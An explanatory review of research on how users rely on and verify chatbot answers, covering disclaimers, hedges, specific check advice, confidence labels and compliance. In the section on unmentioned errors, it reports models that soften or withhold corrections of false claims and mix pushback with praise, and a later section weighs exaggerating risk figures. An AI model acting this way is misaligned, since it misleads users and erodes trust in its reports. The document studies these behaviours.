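*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examines how users respond to chatbots' answers, using 489,283 pairs of an assistant's answer and the user's next message. Some pairs come from ShareChat, a collection of conversations that people shared publicly, from which the study used those with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. The rest come from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share for research. The most recent conversations are from October 2025.

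In about three-quarters of the pairs, the answer made a claim or recommendation that someone could check, and the user's reply engaged with it. A language model sorted these 368,644 replies into three groups:

| User's next message | Label | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Carries on without questioning the answer | accepting | asks a follow-up question |
| Asks the assistant for evidence or confirmation | checking | "What is your source?" |
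| Disputes the answer or offers a correction | challenging | "The notice says Monday" |

Checking here means only asking the assistant itself questions, which may catch few errors. The accept-or-check rule uses the term more broadly.

Users questioned or disputed 28.7% of the answers and accepted the rest. Among conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users in the most sceptical tenth questioned or disputed more than 70% of the answers. That tenth included 14.0% of the conversations about technical problems and 5.2% of those about writing.

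### Sources, hedges and suggestions to check

Biswas and Lin looked for eleven features in each answer, mostly by searching for set patterns of words. The features included uncertainty cues, such as "may be", and what they call verification prompts, such as a suggestion to consult a primary source.

Answers often mentioned research, reports or experts but rarely included a link. A search flagged such mentions in 31.9% of answers and found a written web address in 1.33%, a ratio of about 24 to 1. A person who reviewed about 20 of the flagged answers agreed with only two-thirds of the flags, which would reduce the ratio to about 16 to 1. The count of links may also be too low, because the saved conversations don't always include sources the user saw on screen. Even so, many users who wanted to check a claim would have had to find the source themselves.

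Uncertainty cues appeared in 62% of Grok's answers. Cues this common give users little help in deciding which answers to check, unless their wording varies with the chance of an error.

The next table shows how each feature was related to the user's reply, after adjusting for the topic, the model, and the answer's length and position in the conversation. A value of 1 means no relationship. If users normally asked for support 10 times for every 70 answers they accepted, a value of 1.23 would mean they asked about 12 times for every 70.

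| Feature of the answer | Asking for support, relative to accepting | Disputing, relative to accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Verification prompt | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Disclaimer | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Uncertainty cue | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Mention of research or experts | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Confident wording | 0.96 | 1.08 |

After an assistant suggested checking an answer, users were somewhat more likely to ask for support for it and also more likely to dispute it. The suggestion may not have caused either response, because assistants may suggest a check when a question is hard or an answer looks weak, and users might have questioned those answers anyway.

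The relationship also depended on the subject. In technical conversations, uncertainty cues went with slightly more requests for support (1.08) and fewer disputes (0.86). Overall, the features of an answer predicted the user's reply poorly. They scored 0.551 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, compared with 0.592 for the conversation's opening topic, the purpose of the first request and the position in the conversation.

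### Checks outside the chat

Most good advice to check an answer refers the user to another source, such as a form's instructions or a medicine label. Conversation logs don't record what happens when the user checks it. Suppose an assistant tells a parent to compare a dose with the label. If the parent finds that the dose is right and returns with a question about side effects, the study records the reply as accepting the answer. If the label contradicts the answer and the parent says so, the study records a challenge. If the parent never returns, the study excludes the answer because no message follows it. This omission could be important, since the final answer in a conversation may be the one the user acts on.

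Users could therefore follow every recommendation to check elsewhere without raising the study's rate of checking. The study also can't show whether users checked too little. That would require knowing which answers were wrong, how much harm the errors would do and how much effort a check would take. Accepting 71% of answers could be sensible if most were right or the stakes were low.

The labels also add some uncertainty. One person reviewed samples and agreed with 81% of the accepting labels, 89% of the checking labels and 92% of the challenging labels. Biswas and Lin didn't estimate how many requests for support the labelling model missed.

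### Errors that go unmentioned

A model can recognise an error when someone asks about it and still not mention it otherwise. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tests this with false statements made from multiple-choice exam questions, such as the claim that sunspots increase every hundred years. (The cycle takes about eleven.) Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, saw the statements in five languages and in three kinds of request:

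- a user asks whether the statement is true
- a student preparing for an exam asks for search terms or study resources related to it
- a professor asks for academic papers related to it

Models generally pushed back less when the student or professor asked for information than when a user asked whether the statement was true. The gap was smaller for the two Qwen models than for the others. Across all seven models, 65.3% of replies to the student and professor contained some pushback. Models also pushed back less when the user attributed the statement to a textbook than to a friend.

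When models did push back, usually fewer than half of their replies said outright that the statement was wrong. Others used phrases such as "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification", which a student could easily take to mean that the statement is roughly right. In 29.4% of all replies to requests for information, the model mixed pushback with praise or agreement, usually with the praise or agreement first. The researchers' study of 300 people suggests that such replies may fail to correct a mistaken belief.

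One likely reason for the gap is that some requests don't require a model to judge the claim. A model asked whether a statement is true has to judge it, but a model asked for search terms about sunspots can suggest them without judging the claim about their timing. A model may also notice the error and not mention it, as some seem to have done in Luo and colleagues' test. OpenAI's guidance against deliberately withholding important information would cover a model that noticed the error, but perhaps not one that never judged the claim, because it has nothing to withhold.

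All the errors in this experiment came from the user, whereas advice about whether to check an answer is usually about the model's own answer. Reluctance to contradict the user might matter less in that case. But models can be more confident in an answer when it appears as their own, which would make them less likely to warn about it. The experiment doesn't show which effect is stronger.

A tester could check whether an assistant recommends verification without being asked by keeping the same wrong answer from the assistant and varying only the user's next message. In one version the user asks, "Should I check this before I use it?" In the other, the user says, "Thanks, I'll use that," and asks for help with the next step. If the model recommends a check only in the first version, it can give the right advice but doesn't give it unprompted. A developer could then add a separate call in which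 the model judges each answer before the user sees it.

### Disclaimer, hedge and specific advice

Once a model has a reason to warn the user, it still has to decide what to say. Suppose a doctor has prescribed 180 mg of a liquid medicine for a child, and a parent asks an assistant how many millilitres that is. The parent doesn't mention the strength of the medicine. The assistant assumes that 5 ml contains 120 mg and answers 7.5 ml. It could add any of these warnings:

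| Form | Wording |
|---|---|
| Standing disclaimer | "AI can make mistakes. Please consult a health professional about medicines." |
| Hedge | "The right amount is probably 7.5 ml, but I'm not completely certain." |
| Specific advice | "I assumed that the medicine contains 120 mg in 5 ml. If it contains 250 mg in 5 ml, 7.5 ml would be about twice the prescribed dose. Check the strength on the label before you give it, and ask a pharmacist for the right amount if it isn't 120 mg in 5 ml." |

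The standing disclaimer applies to every answer about medicines, so it can't help the parent tell a doubtful answer from a safe one. A parent who always followed it would end up checking everything.

The hedge at least gives some idea of how likely the answer is to be right, provided the assistant hedges more when it is less reliable. But "probably" could mean 60% or 95%, and the parent doesn't learn what might be wrong. Here the arithmetic is correct, and the only doubt is about the strength of the medicine. A parent who redid the calculation with the same strength would get 7.5 ml again and feel reassured.

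The specific advice tells the parent which claim is doubtful, what could happen if it is wrong and how to check it. It can also make checking worthwhile by pointing to a quicker way to do it. Suppose an answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the user could spend 20 minutes asking an expert or half a minute reading a label. If both checks would catch the error, asking the expert is worthwhile only when an error would be worse than losing 400 minutes, while reading the label is worthwhile when it would be worse than losing 10. For a child's medicine, either check is probably worth making, but for many everyday answers only the shorter one would be.

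Advice to check one specific thing helps catch only that kind of error. Reading the label wouldn't reveal that the parent had misread the prescription, and a precise warning about one claim could make the rest of the answer seem safer than it is. To give specific advice, the assistant also has to know which part of the answer is doubtful. If it doesn't, it should say so and recommend checking the whole answer instead of inventing a weakness.

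The verification-prompt category in Biswas and Lin's study covers any suggestion to check a claim or consult a source. It probably includes both the standing disclaimer and the specific advice, so the values of 1.23 and 1.24 can't show whether specific advice works better.

### When the user hasn't stated any costs

Parents who ask about a dose rarely say how bad a mistake would be, but an assistant can infer that giving a child twice the prescribed dose could do serious harm. It also knows that reading the label takes a few seconds, which is enough to recommend the check. In other conversations, the best clue to how much a mistake would matter is often how the person will use the answer, such as whether a tax figure is for a rough budget or a tax return.

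Sometimes the conversation fits two plausible cases that call for different advice. In the earlier example with p = 0.95 and a perfect check that costs 2, a user who would lose 10 from an error should accept the answer, but one who would lose 100 should check it. The assistant can either give everyone the same advice or ask each user about the stakes.

| Share of users with high stakes | Best advice without asking | Average cost without asking | Average cost after asking | Value of the question |
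|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | accept | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| 33% | either | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% | check | 2.00 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 90% | check | 2.00 | 1.85 | 0.15 |

The value of asking the user a question is the chance that the default advice is wrong for them, multiplied by the regret when it is. If this value is greater than the trouble of replying, the assistant should ask. The question is most useful when neither accepting nor checking the answer is clearly better. It has no value when every plausible reply would lead to the same advice, such as when every user would lose more than 40 from an error.

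Often the assistant can avoid the extra exchange by giving conditional advice, such as "This is fine for a rough budget, but check it against the form before you file." The user can then pick the case that applies. This works only if the assistant notices that the stakes are missing, and the small models that Yamin and colleagues tested were poor at noticing this until they had extra training.

Asking the user a question is better than giving conditional advice when the reply would change the answer. In the medicine example, the assistant could ask for the strength on the label before giving an amount. The parent would have to read the label anyway to follow the specific advice. Asking first lets the assistant calculate the amount from the real strength, so the parent never sees a figure based on a guess.

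## What people do with the advice

Telling a parent to read a medicine label prevents a wrong dose only if the parent reads it. The scores for total cost and regret measure the quality of reliance advice, meaning the checks and errors that would result if someone followed it exactly. Compliance is how often people follow the advice. The joint cost covers the checks and errors that people actually end up with, so it depends on both quality and compliance.

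Suppose two assistants review the same 100 answers, ten of which are wrong, and each recommends checking 20. A check catches any error and counts as a loss of 1. Nobody checks the other 80, and whether people follow a recommendation doesn't depend on whether the answer is wrong.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among the 20 flagged answers | 8 | 5 |
| Recommendations followed | 50% | 90% |
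| Checks made | 10 | 18 |
| Errors caught, on average | 4 | 4.5 |
| Joint cost if an error costs 10 | 70 | 73 |
| Joint cost if an error costs 30 | 190 | 183 |
| Cost at 30 if people followed every recommendation | 80 | 170 |

A gives much better advice, but B's users catch half an error more on average. They also make eight more checks, so B is better overall only if missing an error is more than 16 times as bad as making a check.

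B ranks higher on compliance rate however serious an error is. Its rate would still be 90% if it picked its 20 answers at random and its users caught only 1.8 errors. The number of errors caught also depends on which recommendations people follow, as well as how many. Without following any more of A's advice, its users would catch eight errors instead of the four in the table if the ten answers they checked happened to include all eight flagged errors.

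### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. Over-reliance is accepting wrong answers, and under-reliance is rejecting right ones. A warning that makes people more suspicious of every answer reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured both. They recruited 400 people to answer two logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and to estimate the number of beans in two jars. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that good and bad advice were about equally common. One group saw plain advice, and each of the others saw one of three changes:

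- **Disclaimer:** the same reminder to verify the information followed every piece of advice.
- **Highlighting:** colour marked the words to which the model had given a low probability.
- **Implicit answer:** the advice argued for an answer without stating it, so participants had to work it out.

The analysis covers only cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer. In the table, participants in the jar task count as relying on the advice if they moved their answer more than halfway towards it.

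| Version of the advice | Over-reliance, logic | Under-reliance, logic | Over-reliance, jars | Under-reliance, jars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 34% | 61% | 20% |
| Disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 53% | 26% |
| Highlighting | 38% | 48% | 58% | 20% |
| Implicit answer | 37% | 42% | 45% | 55% |

On the logic questions, highlighting and the implicit answer significantly reduced over-reliance, and the disclaimer's effect was borderline. No version significantly changed under-reliance. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the balance between following good advice and following bad advice. On the jar task, the disclaimer did not significantly improve that balance, and only the implicit answer significantly reduced over-reliance by the measure in the table. The implicit answer also made people ignore good advice more often. That increase was significant when any movement towards the advice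 counted as relying on it (from 9% to 33%), but not by the measure in the table. None of the three versions significantly improved people's final answers in either task.

Adding friction, such as highlighting, can help when the advice is often wrong but do harm when it is usually right. When half the advice was good, highlighting slightly reduced the share of wrong decisions about the logic advice, from 45% to 43%. If people behaved the same way when 90% of the advice was good, highlighting would increase that share from about 36% to 47%.

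The experiment bears only indirectly on advice to check an answer. The researchers asked participants not to consult other sources, so they could only think harder about the advice. The disclaimer was also the same on good and bad advice. Bo and colleagues warn that its effect may fade as people get used to it, a process known as alarm fatigue.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a June 2026 review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, finds that nearly every study it covered measured reliance, but few measured whether people became sceptical or checked anything. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising, though the evidence for them is limited.

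### Confidence labels and trust

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested indicators that could differ from one answer to the next. They showed each of 5,151 US adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer about caring for a plant, calculating an acceleration or taking a blood pressure medicine. The answer was right or wrong, and it came with no indicator, with sources, or with high or low confidence shown as a label, a percentage, a speech bubble or a phrase next to the sources.

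The confidence level made little difference to how accurate participants thought an answer was. On a five-point scale, they rated high-confidence answers 3.77 on average and low-confidence answers 3.62, even though the percentage version showed 85% for high confidence and 30% for low. Participants were no better at recognising errors by themselves, rating right answers 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63 across the whole experiment.

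The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right. Among people who had seen a confidence indicator, trust rose by 0.45 points on average if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. After that, the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect on trust.

These are ratings of a screenshot, and people might act differently on an answer they needed. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users and found that they interpreted confidence scores in different ways, which is one reason a score may fail to prompt a check. Some took the score as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or its agreement with a source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked, so she didn't need to. An explicit recommendation to accept or check leaves less room for such misreadings.

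A survey of 1,000 US chatbot users gives some idea of how often people check answers without being told to. Only 39 said they never verified answers, and 14 said they always did. Looking for more information online was among the most common methods, and asking the chatbot for a confidence level was among the least common. People may overstate how often they check, but the survey covers checks outside the chat, which conversation logs don't record.

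### Learning that an assistant is unreliable

People might learn from experience how far to trust an assistant. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this in four experiments (*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, November 2026). In the first, 123 psychology students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an advisor built on GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, the advisor was always right, right half the time or always wrong. After each conversation, the students learned the correct answer. In the fifth conversation, the advisor argued against the student's answer to a question the student had been unsure about.

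| Advisor's record in the first four conversations | Students who adopted its answer in the fifth |
|---|---|
| Always right | 95% |
| Right half the time | 80% |
| Always wrong | 61% |

The students took the advisor's record into account, but most still switched to its answer even when it had been wrong all four times. The researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance, given how unsure they were. The instructions had told everyone that the advisor might be wrong and that they should think critically.

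When the researchers stopped revealing the correct answers, an assistant's record no longer reliably affected whether people adopted its answers. Jones and colleagues report that with feedback, people adopted the answers of a helpful assistant 67% of the time and those of a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the rates were 38% for the helpful assistant and 48% for the wrong one. The assistants were told to be as persuasive as possible, even when wrong, so ordinary assistants may be easier to resist.

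With reliance advice, users get this kind of feedback mainly when they check an answer. They can therefore notice an overcautious assistant wasting their time more easily than an overconfident one letting errors through. If developers respond mainly to complaints, this could push assistants towards recommending too few checks. This is an inference that these experiments didn't test.

### When an assistant sometimes says nothing

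Even good advice can lose its effect when repeated. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make eight personal finance decisions with help from an AI model. Each decision had two good options, and the advice always favoured one of them. One group got advice every time. The other group saw "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions, chosen at random. Instructions to this group had said that the assistant would advise only when its input was likely to help.

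On the last two decisions, both groups got advice, and the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option. They analyzed data from 455 people and classed as experts the 115 who rated their own financial skills highest.

| Group | Advice every time | Advice sometimes withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The fall among the other participants wasn't statistically significant, but the difference between the two groups' responses was. A further analysis suggests that the assistant's occasional silence kept experts from starting to ignore its advice. Among experts who had first picked a poor option, those who always got advice followed it 56.7% of the time early on and 41.4% later. Among those whose assistant was sometimes silent, the rate rose from 60.6% to 67.2%. This comparison is based on only 182 decisions.

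Experts also reported less mental effort when the assistant was sometimes silent, 2.14 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64. The researchers think this explains the higher acceptance, but they estimate that it accounts for only about 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point increase.

Wolczynski and colleagues studied advice about what to choose, not about whether to check. Although the advice was identical every time, non-experts followed it almost twice as often as experts did, so one compliance rate can't describe all users. If the same pattern holds for warnings, an assistant that comments on every answer could lose the attention of the users who feel most competent.

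### Stakes and effort

The accept-or-check rule implies that people should be more careful when an error would have worse consequences for them. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether they are in five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each person answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could always say "I don't know". Some could ask an AI model, which the researchers chose because it got nearly all of these questions wrong. In three of the experiments, some participants gained $0.10 for each right answer and lost $0.10 for each wrong one, so they could expect to gain from answering only if they were more likely to be right than wrong.

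The table shows one of these experiments, which had 843 participants and reminded the paid groups of the stakes before every question.

| | No payment | Gain or lose $0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI: "I don't know" | 32% | 41% |
| Without AI: right answers | 28% | 27% |
| With AI: "I don't know" | 2% | 8% |
| With AI: right answers | 11% | 16% |

Payment made people more careful. Those with access to the AI model consulted it on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and they got more answers right. But they still answered 76% of the questions wrongly. Under the payment rule, that comes to an average loss of $0.36 over the six questions, compared with $0.03 for people without the AI model and nothing for someone who always said "I don't know". The results were similar in another experiment, where the AI answer appeared without anyone asking for it.

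Because the AI model was almost always wrong, these figures don't show how much people over-rely on a typical assistant. Following a usually accurate assistant would often be sensible. The stakes were also tiny, and larger stakes might have had more effect. The results show how stakes affect reliance but not checking, because Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether people looked anything up.

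The evidence on the effort of checking is less direct. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of how chatbots' clarifying questions affect users, cites earlier research in which making verification more worthwhile reduced over-reliance. Blanchard and colleagues account for the effects of sources and explanations in a similar way. Sources make an answer easier to check, and people who see them rely less on wrong answers. An explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to check, and it can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers.

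*Verification Without Distrust* (2026) argues that checking takes less effort with chatbots than with many older decision aids, because users can look up a fact, generate another response or ask for the reasoning. Generating another response or asking for the reasoning may catch few errors if the model repeats its mistake. Even looking at a source can be too much trouble for some users. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees said she probably wouldn't read the sources if she was in a rush, and several wanted to see the relevant passage next to the claim it supported. An assistant may therefore help more by finding the right line of a tax form than by repeatedly telling the user to check the form.

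### Justifications that help people find errors

An assistant could also explain why an answer is right and let the user judge. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, call the degree to which such a justification helps people tell right answers from wrong ones its error verifiability. To measure it, they have a rater judge each answer without the justification and then collect a judgement made with it. They sort the answers into four groups:

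- wrong answers that the rater accepted without the justification
- wrong answers that the rater rejected without it
- right answers that the rater rejected without it
- right answers that the rater accepted without it

The score is the share of verdicts that are correct when raters see the justification, averaged over the four groups. If a model is right 90% of the time and a rater accepts every answer, 90% of the rater's verdicts are correct. But the share is 0 in the two groups where the model is wrong and 1 in the two where it is right, so the score is 0.5, the same as for guessing.

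In one test, 19 undergraduates judged answers to competition mathematics problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the justification. With about 150 judgements of each kind, the difference is roughly four judgements, which is too small to be evidence that justifications do harm. But the justifications didn't visibly help these students, who could already judge most of the answers correctly.

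The other results come from language models acting as raters. These raters agreed moderately well with the students, though Zhu and colleagues tested this only on mathematics. Over successive stages of training, two small models became much more accurate, but their verifiability scores hardly changed. For one of them, training on people's preferences made errors in school mathematics harder to find. Among wrong answers that raters had accepted without a justification, the share they caught when given one fell from 71.7% to 60.2%. Across seven models, the more accurate ones also tended to have lower verifiability scores. This may partly be because stronger models make mistakes mainly on difficult questions, where errors are harder to see.

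New information helped, but changing the style of the justification or adding well-calibrated expressions of confidence did not. For mathematics, the researchers compared a solution with the model's other attempts at the same problem and rewrote the justification to show any disagreement. For factual questions, they added the results of an outside fact-check.

A confident explanation of why an answer is safe to accept may persuade the user without helping them judge the answer. A comment such as "I got a different total when I worked this out again" is more useful because it gives the user something specific to investigate.

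### Whether to adjust advice to people's behaviour

People don't follow advice exactly, so a developer has to choose between the advice that would work best if followed exactly and the advice that would produce the best joint result given what people are likely to do.

The two targets often lead to the same advice. Let q be the chance that a person checks after a recommendation to check, and a the chance that the person checks after a recommendation to accept. As before, p is the chance that the answer is right, d the share of errors that a check catches, L the error cost and c the checking cost. Recommending a check instead of acceptance lowers the expected cost by

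(q − a)(d(1 − p)L − c).

If q is larger than a, this is positive exactly when d(1 − p)L is larger than c, which is the original rule. Low compliance reduces the value of good advice but doesn't change which advice is good. If people follow only half of an assistant's warnings whatever it does, adding warnings about answers that aren't worth checking only leads people to make more unnecessary checks.

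Adjusting the advice makes sense only if the number or wording of the warnings changes how often people follow them. Suppose checking each of ten answers has a net benefit of 4 units, and checking each of another 20 has a net benefit of 0.5. Someone who follows every warning gains 50 units if the assistant flags all 30 answers and 40 if it flags only the first ten. But if people follow 80% of the warnings when there are ten and only 40% when there are 30, they gain an average of 32 units with the shorter list and 20 with the longer one.

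Alarm fatigue and the experts' declining interest in constant advice make this pattern plausible, though neither shows how quickly people would tire of warnings about checking. The assistant can also shorten the list without misleading anyone by saying that ten answers need checking first and the other 20 are worth checking if there is time. A user who wants to follow the advice exactly still has all the information.

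Exaggerating the risk is harder to defend, but there is an argument for it. Suppose an answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, an error costs the user $100, and a check that catches every error costs $2. Checking then saves $3 on average. Suppose also that people check half the time when the assistant reports a 5% risk, and 90% of the time when it reports 30%. Reporting 30% would raise the average saving from $1.50 to $2.70. Where errors can do severe harm, as in medicine or law, a developer might think the gain justifies the exaggeration.

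However, the false figure harms the people who take the assistant most seriously, those who use it to calculate their own expected loss. If a user would lose only 20 from an error, the expected loss at the true 5% risk is 1, so the answer isn't worth checking. At a 30% risk, the expected loss would appear to be 6, and the user would check unnecessarily.

Exaggerating the risk can also make users trust the assistant less. If it gives a 30% risk of error when the real risk is 5%, a user who checks 20 such answers would expect six errors but find one on average. If the risk really were 30%, the chance of finding no more than one would be below 1%, so an attentive user would soon notice the exaggeration. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, feedback reduced the share of students who gave in to the consistently wrong advisor from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth. Those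 students were reacting to wrong answers, not exaggerated risks, but users who find that most warnings are false alarms could discount later ones in the same way, and might then not check an answer even when the assistant accurately warns of a 30% risk.

Warren and colleagues suggest a milder adjustment, arguing that cautious confidence indicators may be preferable because trust fell more after confident wrong answers than after hesitant right ones. But trust would normally fall after a wrong answer and rise after a right one whatever confidence was shown, so this comparison is weak support for understating confidence. The accept-or-check rule already accounts for serious harm through L, so also lowering the stated confidence would count that harm twice.

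Some ways of tailoring the advice to the person simply make it more accurate. A user who can't follow the instructions on a tax form will catch fewer errors by reading them, so d is lower and the assistant should suggest a different check. Wolczynski and colleagues cite earlier systems that work on a similar principle, giving advice only where it is likely to improve on the person's own judgement.

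It is better to state the risk honestly and adapt the number, order and wording of the warnings and the ease of the check. Experiments are needed to find out how much to adapt them. None of the studies described here gave people a recommendation to accept or check each answer and then recorded whether they checked it. A trial could do this, using the same answers and risk estimates for every group and varying only the number of warnings. Adding up the effort people spend on checks and the harm from the errors they miss would show when a shorter list works better than a complete one.
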